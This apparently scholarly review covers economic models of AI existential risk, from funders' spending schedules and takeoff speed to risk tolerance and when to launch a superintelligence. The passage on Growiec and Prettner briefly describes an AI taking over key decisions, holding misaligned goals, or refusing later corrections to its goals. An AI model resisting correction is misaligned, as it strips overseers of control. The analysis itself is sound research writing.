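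An error makes the numerical results for the alarm hard to trust. The economist Phil Trammell pointed out that the value of spending after the alarm, relative to spending before it, depends on the unit of money. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.3, counting in dollars instead of millions of dollars makes late spending look 32 times less productive relative to early spending. Cook replied that the main results avoid the problem because they have no alarm. The random draws avoid it too, because they use the same exponent before and after the alarm. Cook planned to use a single exponent in a future version, with a multiplier for the later period, but has since said that he never computed the corrected results.

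There may also be no alarm to wait for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against relying on one in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he says that if astronomers saw an alien ship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. The alarm in the model is also never false, which makes any plan that depends on it look better than it is.

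### The value of better forecasts

If the schedule depends so much on when AGI arrives, better forecasts may be worth paying for. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, took two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039, and calculated how much a funder loses by following the schedule for the wrong one.

In his summary, Cook puts the gain at 40 percent for a funder who switches from being nearly certain of the later forecast to being nearly certain of the earlier one, and at 20 percent for the opposite switch. His detailed figures show the reverse order. A funder who plans for the later forecast when the earlier one is right gets U = 0.178 and could have had 0.213, or 20 percent more. A funder who makes the opposite mistake gets 0.127 and could have had 0.172, or 35 percent more. Cook probably swapped the two cases in the summary, since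 he also writes that the largest gains go to people who are wrongly confident that AGI is near. These people spend money early that could have earned years of interest.

A funder gains almost nothing by shifting less than ten percentage points of belief from one forecast to the other, and very little even by moving from 40 to 60 percent. Spending in 2022 was well below the best schedule for either forecast, so a funder could follow the main advice, to spend more, without deciding which forecast is right.

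### Objections and replies

Trammell thought the general approach was sound for someone who controls the whole safety budget, but he considered the model's errors large enough to make its numbers unreliable. A funder with only part of the budget has to consider how others will respond, for example by spending less when it spends more. The problem then becomes a game, and Trammell's own work on such games leads to different conclusions. Cook accepted the point but thought that people working on AI risk have similar enough goals to count as one funder. He also doubted that AI companies put less effort into safety because outsiders work on it.

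Another reader thought that spending so much more would clearly be a bad idea and that the model must therefore be wrong, perhaps because funders were already paying for every project that seemed worthwhile, or because a reputation for extravagance would do harm. The model leaves out both possibilities, because x^0.3 always rises with x, so the last dollar always does some good. This is a serious weakness in the higher recommendations. A funder moving from 3 to 30 percent a year would need ten times as many projects, or projects ten times the size, and Cook and Corlouer write that funders were short of both good projects and the capacity to vet them.

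A third reader thought the 2 percent discount rate was much too high because the model already counts AI risk separately. That rate implies a 79 percent chance that something else makes the funder's work irrelevant by 2100. A lower rate would favour saving.

The objection about the timing of peak spending concerns the paper's second model. In that model, the funder chooses between building capacity, such as skills and trust, and using it up on direct work, most of which is out of date within two years. For median AGI arrival dates of 2040 and 2050, the funder should use up no more than about 3 percent of its capacity a year at first, and should use it most heavily after the single most likely arrival date. One reader wondered whether a result this odd refuted the model. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is worthwhile as long as capacity grows faster than the probability of AGI declines,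 and they assume capacity grows by 40 percent a year at first and 20 percent later.

The shape of the arrival curve makes the result less strange. A log-normal distribution with a median of 2040 and a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2060 peaks around 2027. More than half of the probability falls after that, so a funder that had used up its capacity by then would be unprepared in most cases. The objection does show how much the advice depends on the curve. A log-normal distribution starts at zero, which leaves little chance of AGI in the first few years, and Cook and Corlouer concede that giving those years more weight would raise early spending.

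Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is how it treats outside research. In the model, the funder pays for all safety research, although in reality universities and AI companies do some too. If outsiders do a great deal of it, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters.

### Inputs that have changed since 2022

In October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040, about 18 years away. By July 2026, it was October 2032, about six years away. That is sooner than the eight years in the table's first column, where the recommended spending rates are 25 percent and up, so the change strongly favors faster spending.

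The paper counted $32.3 billion in effective altruist fortunes, but $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and disappeared when the company collapsed. Without his fortune, the growth since 2015 drops from about 20 percent a year to about 6 percent. Less capital and slower growth both lower the optimal spending rate, although even at 5 percent growth it stays above what funders were spending. Halving the capital also cuts U from 0.317 to 0.219. New donors would offset some of these losses.

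AI systems now do part of the research, but the model doesn't account for this because it treats capability and safety research as independent. Cook and Corlouer suggest that anyone who expects a slow takeoff with highly capable AI tools could represent it as a fire alarm with high returns to research. If η were 0.3 in that period instead of 0.05, ten times the money would buy twice as much research instead of 12 percent more, so the funder would have reason to save more for it.

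Saving money to buy AI research labour during takeoff works only if AI companies are willing to sell it and takeoff lasts long enough for funders to buy it. Cook guesses that capital most likely won't be useful by then, so he favours giving more aggressively now. He is probably right about a takeoff of a few months, when a funder would barely have time to make its grants. In a five-year takeoff, the same money could buy several years of research from steadily better AI systems, so keeping a reserve looks much more sensible.

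## Trammell and Aschenbrenner: whether faster growth adds risk

Cook and Corlouer take the arrival date of AGI as given. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether reaching dangerous technology sooner is itself more dangerous. They argue that faster progress usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, even if it raises the danger for a while. Their argument covers all technology, from nuclear weapons to engineered viruses, over centuries. An AI takeoff is narrower and much shorter, so the result has to be worked out again for that case.

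Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft alone, and it was online by March 2020. In it, inventors work on either ordinary technology or safety technology, and a larger economy runs a greater risk each year. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth may still be worth it, because a society that gets rich sooner turns to safety sooner and lives through fewer dangerous years. Aschenbrenner allowed that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly. In the simpler joint version, technology grows at a fixed rate, and a planner chooses only how much consumption to give up for safety.

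### Hazard that depends only on technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start without a planner. The hazard h depends only on the level of technology, A, which here means the technology of a whole civilisation. If technology advances at speed v, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(A) / v(A) dA

Dividing the amount of technology gained by the speed of growth gives the time spent gaining it. Suppose the world takes 50 years to get through a dangerous stage at a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, so the cumulative hazard is H = 0.1. At twice the speed and the same annual hazard, the stage takes 25 years and H = 0.05, though people alive at the time may notice only that the danger has arrived earlier.

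Total hazard over all future time is finite only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough. Otherwise catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary burst of progress doesn't change that. A permanent halt to progress also makes catastrophe certain, since any hazard above zero then continues forever, but it may take a long time. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe takes about 690 years to reach one half.

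This version gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. It also assumes that all technologies speed up together, vaccines along with viruses.

### Why richer societies buy more safety

The planner supplies a reason. A is now also the most that society could consume, and the planner chooses the fraction x that it does consume. The rest pays for safety measures such as pandemic monitoring, or is output that society forgoes by banning risky methods. With the paper's exponents renamed m and n, the hazard is

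h = c · A^m · x^n

The constant c sets the units. New technology raises the hazard if the planner leaves x unchanged, because m is positive, and the first cuts to consumption reduce the hazard the most, because n is greater than 1. With m = 1 and n = 2, a society that doubles its technology and keeps its consumption constant halves x, so the hazard is multiplied by 2 × ¼, or ½.

The planner maximises

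∫ e^(−ρt) · e^(−H(t)) · u(C) dt, where u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

Here C = A · x is consumption, ρ is the discount rate, and e^(−H(t)) is the probability that civilisation has survived until time t. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At γ = 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about 2.8 times as much to one person as to someone twice as rich.

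Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, the best choice of x satisfies

C^(1−γ) = n · h · W

where W is the value of civilisation's future. The left side gives the benefit of raising consumption by a small percentage. The right side gives the harm, because 1 percent more consumption raises the hazard by n percent and puts W at risk. If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as society gets richer, while W rises towards a ceiling. The hazard therefore has to fall. At γ = 1.5, with W close to its ceiling, four times the consumption goes with half the hazard.

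Extra consumption is worth a lot to a poor society and its future is worth less, so the planner sets x = 1 and lets the hazard rise with technology. The hazard later falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have also proposed it for pollution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate it with technology growing by 2 percent a year, a discount rate of 2 percent, γ = 1.5, m = 1 and n = 2. They choose the other values so that the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. With these values, civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving from today onward. A sudden jump equal to ten years of progress raises this chance by 0.7 percentage points, because the world skips those ten years of hazard.

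Faster growth can have a second benefit. If the planner expects it, the future is worth more, and this justifies more safety today.

### When survival is impossible

If n is no greater than m, catastrophe is certain in this model unless consumption shrinks to nothing, because advancing technology adds danger at least as fast as society can remove it, even if all the new output is spent on safety.

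Survival also requires γ to be above 1. At γ = 1 the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit. Below 1 the hazard settles at a constant level, because the value of the future grows as fast as the benefit of consumption. Faster growth can then shorten civilisation's life expectancy, since a society that stayed at a low and fairly safe level of technology might last longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take γ = 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. This value makes survival possible in the model, but it describes how people value consumption, and governments may not choose safety as the model's planner does.

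Finally, growth can be too slow. If technology grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, then with the simulation's values that power must exceed five for the hazard summed over all time to be finite. (The paper's printed formula for this threshold swaps m and n.) Under slower growth the hazard still falls, but not fast enough to keep the sum finite.

### Speed, state hazard and step hazard

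So far, all the danger has been state hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider danger from developing new technologies, which corresponds to step hazard, and let it vary with speed v. This hazard per month is proportional to v^z (they write ζ for z). Crossing a given range takes time proportional to 1/v, so the cumulative hazard is proportional to v^(z−1).

For a takeoff at constant speed, let v be the speed as a fraction of full speed. If H_state and H_step are the two cumulative hazards at full speed, then

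H = H_state / v + H_step · v^(z−1)

Halving the speed doubles the state term. If z = 1, the step term stays the same. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes this usual assumption, z = 1, for AI takeoff. If z = 2, halving the speed cuts the monthly hazard from the step term to a quarter but doubles the number of months, so the step term halves.

The difference is large at the levels of danger some forecasters expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a worked example from AI Futures Project in which an 18-month takeoff at full speed has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe (H = 1.39). If all of this were state hazard, halving the speed would raise the chance to 94 percent. If it were all step hazard, halving the speed would leave the chance at 75 percent with z = 1 and lower it to 50 percent with z = 2.

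When both state hazard and step hazard are present, an intermediate speed can be safest. The table uses the same 75 percent as before, with the purely illustrative assumption that one fifth of the cumulative hazard at full speed is state hazard and four fifths is step hazard.

| Speed | Months | State hazard | Step hazard, z = 1 | Chance of catastrophe, z = 1 | Step hazard, z = 2 | Chance of catastrophe, z = 2 |
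|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 9 | 0.14 | 1.11 | 71% | 2.22 | 91% |
| Full | 18 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 75% | 1.11 | 75% |
| Half | 36 | 0.55 | 1.11 | 81% | 0.55 | 67% |
| Quarter | 72 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 89% | 0.28 | 75% |

With z = 1, every slowdown adds risk. With z = 2, half speed is best, and quarter speed is as dangerous as full speed. For any z above 1, setting the derivative of H to zero gives the safest speed:

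v* = (H_state / ((z − 1) · H_step))^(1/z)

For the split in the table, slowing down from full speed lowers risk only if z is above 1.25. If haste adds only slightly to the danger, the extra months of state hazard outweigh the benefit of slowing down.

The newest version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes in its abstract that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, quotes a passage from the paper saying that this rate can be finite when hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard. The blog itself claims that the only way to reduce the impact is to go forward. The paper's claim is more qualified, because the rate that minimises risk can be positive and still far below the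 current one.

Nobody has measured z for AI. It could be above 1 because a developer that trains new models twice as often has half as long to test each one. It could be below 1 if a single monitoring system protects against several risky experiments at once. There is no step hazard during a pause, but if z is above 1 and developers then catch up by moving faster than before, the later steps are more dangerous than they would have been without the pause.

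The comparison also depends on the period over which risk is counted. Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month during takeoff and 0.02 a month once the final system exists. Over the first five years, an 18-month takeoff gives H = 0.18 + 0.84 = 1.02, while a 36-month takeoff gives 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84, because the most dangerous system exists for less of that time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count risk over all future time, which makes the faster takeoff better by 0.18, since the years after takeoff carry the same risk in both cases and only start earlier. Their method is right if further progress ends the danger. If the remedy arrives on a fixed date, such as when a treaty takes effect, the five-year count is the better guide.

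These figures all exclude safety research done in the extra months, which is the main reason people propose slowing down. Enough of this research could reverse the result even when z = 1.

### When the planner responds to speed

Acceleration looks much safer when the planner can adjust x. If the planner doesn't respond, a brief acceleration adds step hazard whenever z is above 1. If the planner is already making sacrifices and responds optimally, the acceleration adds step hazard only if z is above 1 + n/(γ − 1), which is 5 when γ = 1.5 and n = 2.

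This result depends on a drastic cut in consumption. If z = 2 and progress briefly doubles in speed, the planner cuts consumption by 43 percent for as long as the burst lasts. Hazard per month then rises by about a third instead of quadrupling, and the step hazard from that range of technology falls by about a third instead of doubling.

The gain comes partly from an assumption about safety measures. In the model, one cut in consumption protects against two risky experiments if they happen at once, but two cuts are needed if they happen in sequence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find this reasonable for monitoring wastewater, which can detect an outbreak from any number of laboratories. The assumption doesn't hold for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy, and they say the model overstates the effect. AI safety work probably includes both kinds of measure. A good method for detecting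 deception may work on many models, but the tests still have to be run on each one.

### A takeoff too short for policy to respond

In a takeoff of a few months, x may hardly change. If AI multiplies the technology level by ten while the planner is already making some sacrifices, the best response with the simulation's values is to cut x by three quarters. The hazard then falls by 37 percent, and society still consumes two and a half times as much as before. If x stays where it was, the hazard rises tenfold, and speed affects step hazard as it did without a planner.

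Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of how acceleration can backfire when safety doesn't keep up. The hazard is A · x, where x now stands for safety policies and tools that improve on a fixed schedule, x = (1 + t)^(−2), however fast technology grows. If technology, A, grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is finite and civilisation may survive. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that the cumulative hazard has no limit and catastrophe is certain. A fast takeoff could resemble this example, because AI may speed up capability research without speeding up legislatures, courts or international negotiations.

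Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if a policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. They wrote this mainly about state hazard and concede that the effect of speed on step hazard is ambiguous even under good policy. In a six-month takeoff, the failure need not last long, because a one-year delay in responding would cover the whole period.

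Policy may already be poor. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion well over ten years would lower the decade's risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. This would cut the risk by about 5 percent for 0.06 percent of world consumption. It implies that n is at least about 87, compared with 2 in the simulation, so safety would be very cheap at present. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments do far too little even if they discount the future at conventional rates. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, which is 1/400 of what Shulman and Thornley propose spending each year, although his figure excludes the cost of regulation.

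One reader of a copy of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post that announced the first draft, asked why so many of the graphs spanned hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk usually cover 20 to 100. The question still applies to the 2024 version. After its peak, the hazard in the simulation eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Growing wealth could plausibly improve safety over generations, but it is a weak reason to expect improvement during takeoff.

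Some readers have nonetheless applied the result directly to AI. Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article on the 2024 version, ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. The result doesn't support that conclusion. At today's hazard of 0.1 percent a year, waiting ten years before takeoff adds 0.01 to H. If takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, lowering that chance by a quarter of a percentage point is enough to offset the risk added by waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

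The argument for speed is stronger once takeoff has begun, because the systems in use may then be far more dangerous than today's, and each extra month with them adds state hazard. Whether slowing down still helps depends on the size of that hazard, on z, and on how much safety research the extra months produce. Policy can still respond to a fast takeoff if the response is prepared beforehand. For example, a developer could follow a rule that moves compute from customers to safety research as capability rises. This could take effect within weeks, without waiting for society to get richer or for a legislature to act.

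## Jones: how much an economy should spend and how much risk it should accept

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who manages all technology for centuries. Charles Jones, whose research equation most of these models use, has asked two narrower questions about AI alone. His questions are how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth, and how much it should pay to lower a risk it will face anyway.

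### Running a risky AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the following year, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as society runs it. While it runs, it carries a constant hazard h of killing everyone. A planner chooses the running time T to maximise

e^(−hT) · N · u(c₀ · e^(gT)) / ρ

The first factor is the probability of survival, N is the number of people, and u is the value each person gets from a year's consumption. Dividing by the discount rate ρ adds up all future years. For simplicity, the growth and the risk arrive at once, and survivors consume the same amount forever. N and ρ scale the value of every option equally, so they don't affect the choice.

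Running the AI a little longer raises everyone's consumption but puts everyone's life at risk. The planner should stop when

v(c) = g / h

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. If g is 10 percent and h is 1 percent, the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10.

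How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At γ = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's level, so c only has to reach 11/7. v rises faster at γ = 2 because richer people gain less from consuming more but still value staying alive.

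| γ | Growth in consumption | Years of running the AI | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25-fold | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

The row for γ = 1.5, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central value, is calculated with the same formula. The hazard matters just as much. At h = 2 percent, g/h is 5, which is below 6, so the planner does not switch the AI on at any of these values of γ.

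Takeoff speed changes the total risk the planner accepts only if it changes the ratio of the growth rate g to the annual hazard h. If all the danger is step hazard, which comes with each advance in capability, a takeoff twice as fast doubles both g and h, and the planner accepts the same total risk in half the time. If all the danger is state hazard, which accumulates with time, doubling g from 10 to 20 percent leaves h at 1 percent. At γ = 2, the planner runs the AI for 5.5 years, consumption triples, and the accepted risk rises from 4.4 to 5.3 percent.

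### Longer lives

In a second version, the planner decides once whether to adopt the AI. Adoption raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a single, immediate chance of extinction. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept, with and without medical advances that cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. The last column replaces 10 percent growth with infinite consumption.

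| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite consumption adds little, because the value of consumption has a ceiling. Longer lives add far more. After allowing for births, the planner discounts the future at 1 percent a year plus the death rate, so halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent lowers the discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent. The future is then worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years of present life, instead of 1/0.02, or 50. A 25 percent chance of losing 67 years leaves an expected 50, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 25 percent even without any extra growth.

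The planner accepts even more risk when it cares more about future generations. With a discount rate close to zero and infinite consumption, the accepted risk exceeds 90 percent if AI also halves the death rate. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people would consider extinction worse. The high figures also assume that only the risky AI can provide the cures. If a safer AI could provide them a few years later, accepting the risk would only bring them sooner, which is a much smaller benefit.

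### From spending to risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will build AI whatever the risk. It faces a single chance of extinction at the end of a window of T years, and until then it spends a share s of GDP each year on lowering that chance. With simplified notation, the remaining risk is

p(s) = p₀ · [1 − φ + φ · (1 − ξ)^(sT)]

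Here p₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, and ξ is the share of that removable part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. The exponent sT is total spending in years of GDP. In the baseline, p₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is 10 years. Spending can therefore remove at most half the risk, and each year of GDP spent halves what is left of that removable half. The values of φ and ξ are guesses, since there is little evidence on how much such spending reduces risk.

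The best share balances the consumption people give up against the lives they can expect to save:

e^(αs) = α · φ · p₀ · V · (1 − s)², where α = −T · ln(1 − ξ)

V is the value of remaining life at the end of the window, in years of consumption. The factor (1 − s)² comes from setting γ = 2, and it makes each further cut in consumption reduce utility by more than the last.

In the baseline, α is 6.93. American regulators value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live at about $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. Ten years later this person has 30 years left, so the value falls to 135 years of consumption, or 122 after discounting at 1 percent a year. The right side of the equation is then 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − s)², or 4.23 × (1 − s)². The left side is 2^(10s). At s = 10 percent, the left side is 2.0 and the right side is 3.4, so society should spend more. At 20 percent,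 they are 4.0 and 2.7, so it should spend less. The two sides are equal at 15.8 percent of GDP, and spending that much lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3 percent, and doubling it raises the share to 23.2 percent. If spending a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk, the share is 7.2 percent. These figures exclude people not yet born. Including one future generation as large as the present one, with twice as much life ahead of each person, raises the baseline share to 29.5 percent.

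Jones also drew the inputs at random 10 million times, with the initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the draws and zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When the initial risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

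### Counting the cost of every year

These shares are too high by the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, but eliminating all the removable risk is worth only 0.5 percent of 122 years of GDP, or about 0.6 years. The formula in the March 2025 draft seems to count only one year of spending instead of ten.

Dividing the right side by T corrects this. At s = 0, the right side of the baseline equation is then 0.42, so the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety and the best share is zero. With a ten-year window, justifying the same share takes ten times the risk. Spending 8.3 percent of GDP requires a 5 percent risk, and spending 15.8 percent requires a 10 percent risk. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Heavy spending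 is therefore still defensible for someone who shares those estimates and expects most of the danger within ten years.

In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), his business school, Jones maintained that even a 1 percent risk justifies economically large measures. He could still be right if safety spending works much better than the baseline assumes. In the baseline, spending 1 percent of American GDP, about $290 billion, lowers the risk by 0.0035 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion would lower the total risk from existential threats of all kinds by 0.1 percentage points, which is about twenty times as much safety per dollar. At that rate, the first dollar spent would return almost nine dollars' worth of safety.

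### A shorter window

The table shows how the best share changes with the length of the window. The second column uses the draft's formula with a 1 percent risk. The other two count every year's cost and use a 10 percent risk, because at 1 percent every share in them would be zero.

| Window | Share of GDP, draft formula, 1% risk | Share of GDP, every year's cost counted, 10% risk | Remaining risk, every year's cost counted |
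|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10.2% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 10 years | 15.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| 5 years | 16.9% | 28.3% | 6.9% |
| 2 years | 4.4% | 43.8% | 7.7% |
| 1 year | 0% | 51% | 8.5% |

Jones reports the draft formula's results for 5, 10 and 20 years and concludes that a shorter window calls for a somewhat larger share. But below five years the formula gives smaller shares, and below about 1.7 years it gives zero, because it assigns the same total cost to a one-year programme as to a ten-year one, although the shorter programme buys only a tenth as much. If the formula counts every year's cost, the share keeps rising as the window shrinks, because society tries to fit the work into fewer years. In a very short window, society still buys less in total and more of the risk remains.

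No economy could usefully spend 44 percent of its GDP on alignment research for two years. This result is possible in the model because only total spending matters, so a trillion dollars spent in one year works as well as a trillion spread over ten. In Cook and Corlouer's model, by contrast, rushed spending buys much less research. The prospect of a fast takeoff is therefore mainly a reason to spend before the takeoff begins.

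### Growiec and Prettner: extinction now or later

In both of the Jones models with a one-time risk, people who survive it are safe from AI afterwards. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first circulated in 2025, also allow for disaster long after AI takes control. Their scenarios branch four times. AI able to outperform people at every economically valuable task arrives with probability p₁, and it takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals are misaligned from the start with probability p₃. If they are well aligned at first, the AI may still refuse later corrections to them, with probability p₄. Then

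p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · [p₃ + (1 − p₃) · p₄]

If all four probabilities are one half, the chance of doom is 19 percent. The other branches are a world without such AI, a world where people keep control and growth speeds up moderately, and a "cornucopia" where a well-aligned AI runs a fully automated economy.

Doom can happen in several ways. An AI whose goals don't include human welfare might use up the resources people need. An AI that pursues too narrow a measure of human consumption might stop providing something the measure omits, such as fresh water. If the measure is too broad, it might include something lethal. Pollution or other side effects of rapid growth could build up for decades. The AI could also stop working after people have come to depend on it.

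Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much risk a planner would accept in return for growth of 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent. In their baseline, with γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent, which the paper misprints in one sentence as 0.0028 percent. If extinction is certain eventually, the planner accepts the AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. The acceptable immediate risk is 45 percent at γ = 1 and about 0.001 percent at γ = 2.

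These limits are so strict mainly because of how the paper values life. It measures consumption against the minimum needed to survive, and its tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone living on $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. With a value of 6 and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk would be about 16 percent, so the figure of 0.28 percent deserves little weight.

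The paper's estimates of willingness to pay are less sensitive to this choice. At γ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With the lower value of life, it would still give up 80 percent. Growiec and Prettner contrast this with the roughly $50 million that the world spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and conclude that society invests far too little in alignment research. They are probably right, given how low spending is. But their model doesn't specify how spending affects risk, and willingness to pay alone isn't enough to determine how much research to fund.

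The paper also acknowledges that its four probabilities are illustrative guesses, and that its model keeps the discount rate fixed and cannot find the best growth rate or let growth vary over time. A single parameter governs both aversion to risk and willingness to postpone consumption, and Growiec and Prettner doubt that people's everyday saving choices show how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

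### What a race would change

All these models have a single planner who acts for everyone. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the spending paper, Chevalier (2025) points out that preventing extinction protects every country, whichever one pays, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. She uses asteroid defence as a test. By her rough estimate, the United States spent up to $3 billion to lower the ten-year chance of a collision fatal to its population by 0.0012 percentage points. That saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value Jones places on a life ten years from now. Countries outside the United States and Europe spend almost nothing on asteroid defence. Chevalier expects AI to be harder, because a country that holds back also gives up immediate profits.

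The models also take the growth of capability as given. In the spending model, the danger arrives in year T whatever society does, and a dollar buys the same amount of safety in the first year as in the last. The model has no takeoff period in which AI systems begin to do safety research, so it can't show whether to spend money on human researchers now or save it for AI labour later. The planner in *The A.I. Dilemma* can't hold back a finished AI for a year to make it safer. Jones notes that his model leaves out this option, and says that waiting may be best until further delay no longer lowers the risk.

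## Binder and Bostrom: when to launch if waiting makes AI safer

In 2021 Damon Binder wrote down a minimal model of the option that Jones leaves out, holding back a finished AI to make it safer. Humanity faces a constant hazard h of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. A superintelligence that works as intended would end those dangers, but launching one carries a single risk p of extinction, which falls as safety research proceeds. If the launch happens at time t, the chance that humanity survives both is

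V = e^(−ht) · (1 − p)

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives the best moment to launch:

(−dp/dt) / (1 − p) = h

The left side is the growth rate of the chance of a successful launch. Humanity should wait while that chance grows faster than h, and launch once its growth slows to h. If the risk p falls at a constant proportional rate k, this happens when p reaches h/(h + k). In Binder's example, k is 10 percent a year and h is 0.1 percent, so humanity should launch when the risk has fallen to about 1 percent. That takes 39 years if the risk starts at 50 percent.

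A government that mainly fears its own destruction has a higher h. If h is 1 percent a year, it would launch once the risk fell to 9 percent. Binder therefore worried that publishing a safety technique could backfire by making the risk low enough for a selfish actor to launch, but still too high for humanity's good. This worry needs an extra assumption, because if the risk falls by 10 percent a year anyway, it soon reaches 9 percent without the technique, and publishing only makes the launch slightly earlier and safer.

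Stephen McAleese did a related calculation in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). He guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On these numbers, delay lowers total risk as long as all other dangers add less than one point a year. Toby Ord's estimates for dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add up to roughly 0.003 points a year, so only new technologies such as synthetic biology could justify launching sooner. Binder's rule gives a higher break-even rate of 2 percent a year, because a one-point gain is 2 percent of the initial 50 percent chance of success.

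### Counting only people now alive

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers the same trade-off but arrives at much shorter delays. Bostrom, a philosopher, had argued in earlier papers that preventing extinction matters mainly because extinction would keep future generations from existing. This working paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. It also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

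About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. The average person has about 40 years left. At the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose the only options are to launch now, with a risk x of killing everyone, or never to launch. Launching gives the longer expected life if

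(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. In Jones's model, AI halves the death rate, whereas Bostrom assumes it divides the rate by 35.

### How long to wait

The 97 percent figure is a poor guide to action, because it leaves out the option of launching later. Bostrom's timing model adds it. Let m₀ be the death rate before launch, 1/40 a year, and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at the rate k. Expected remaining life is then

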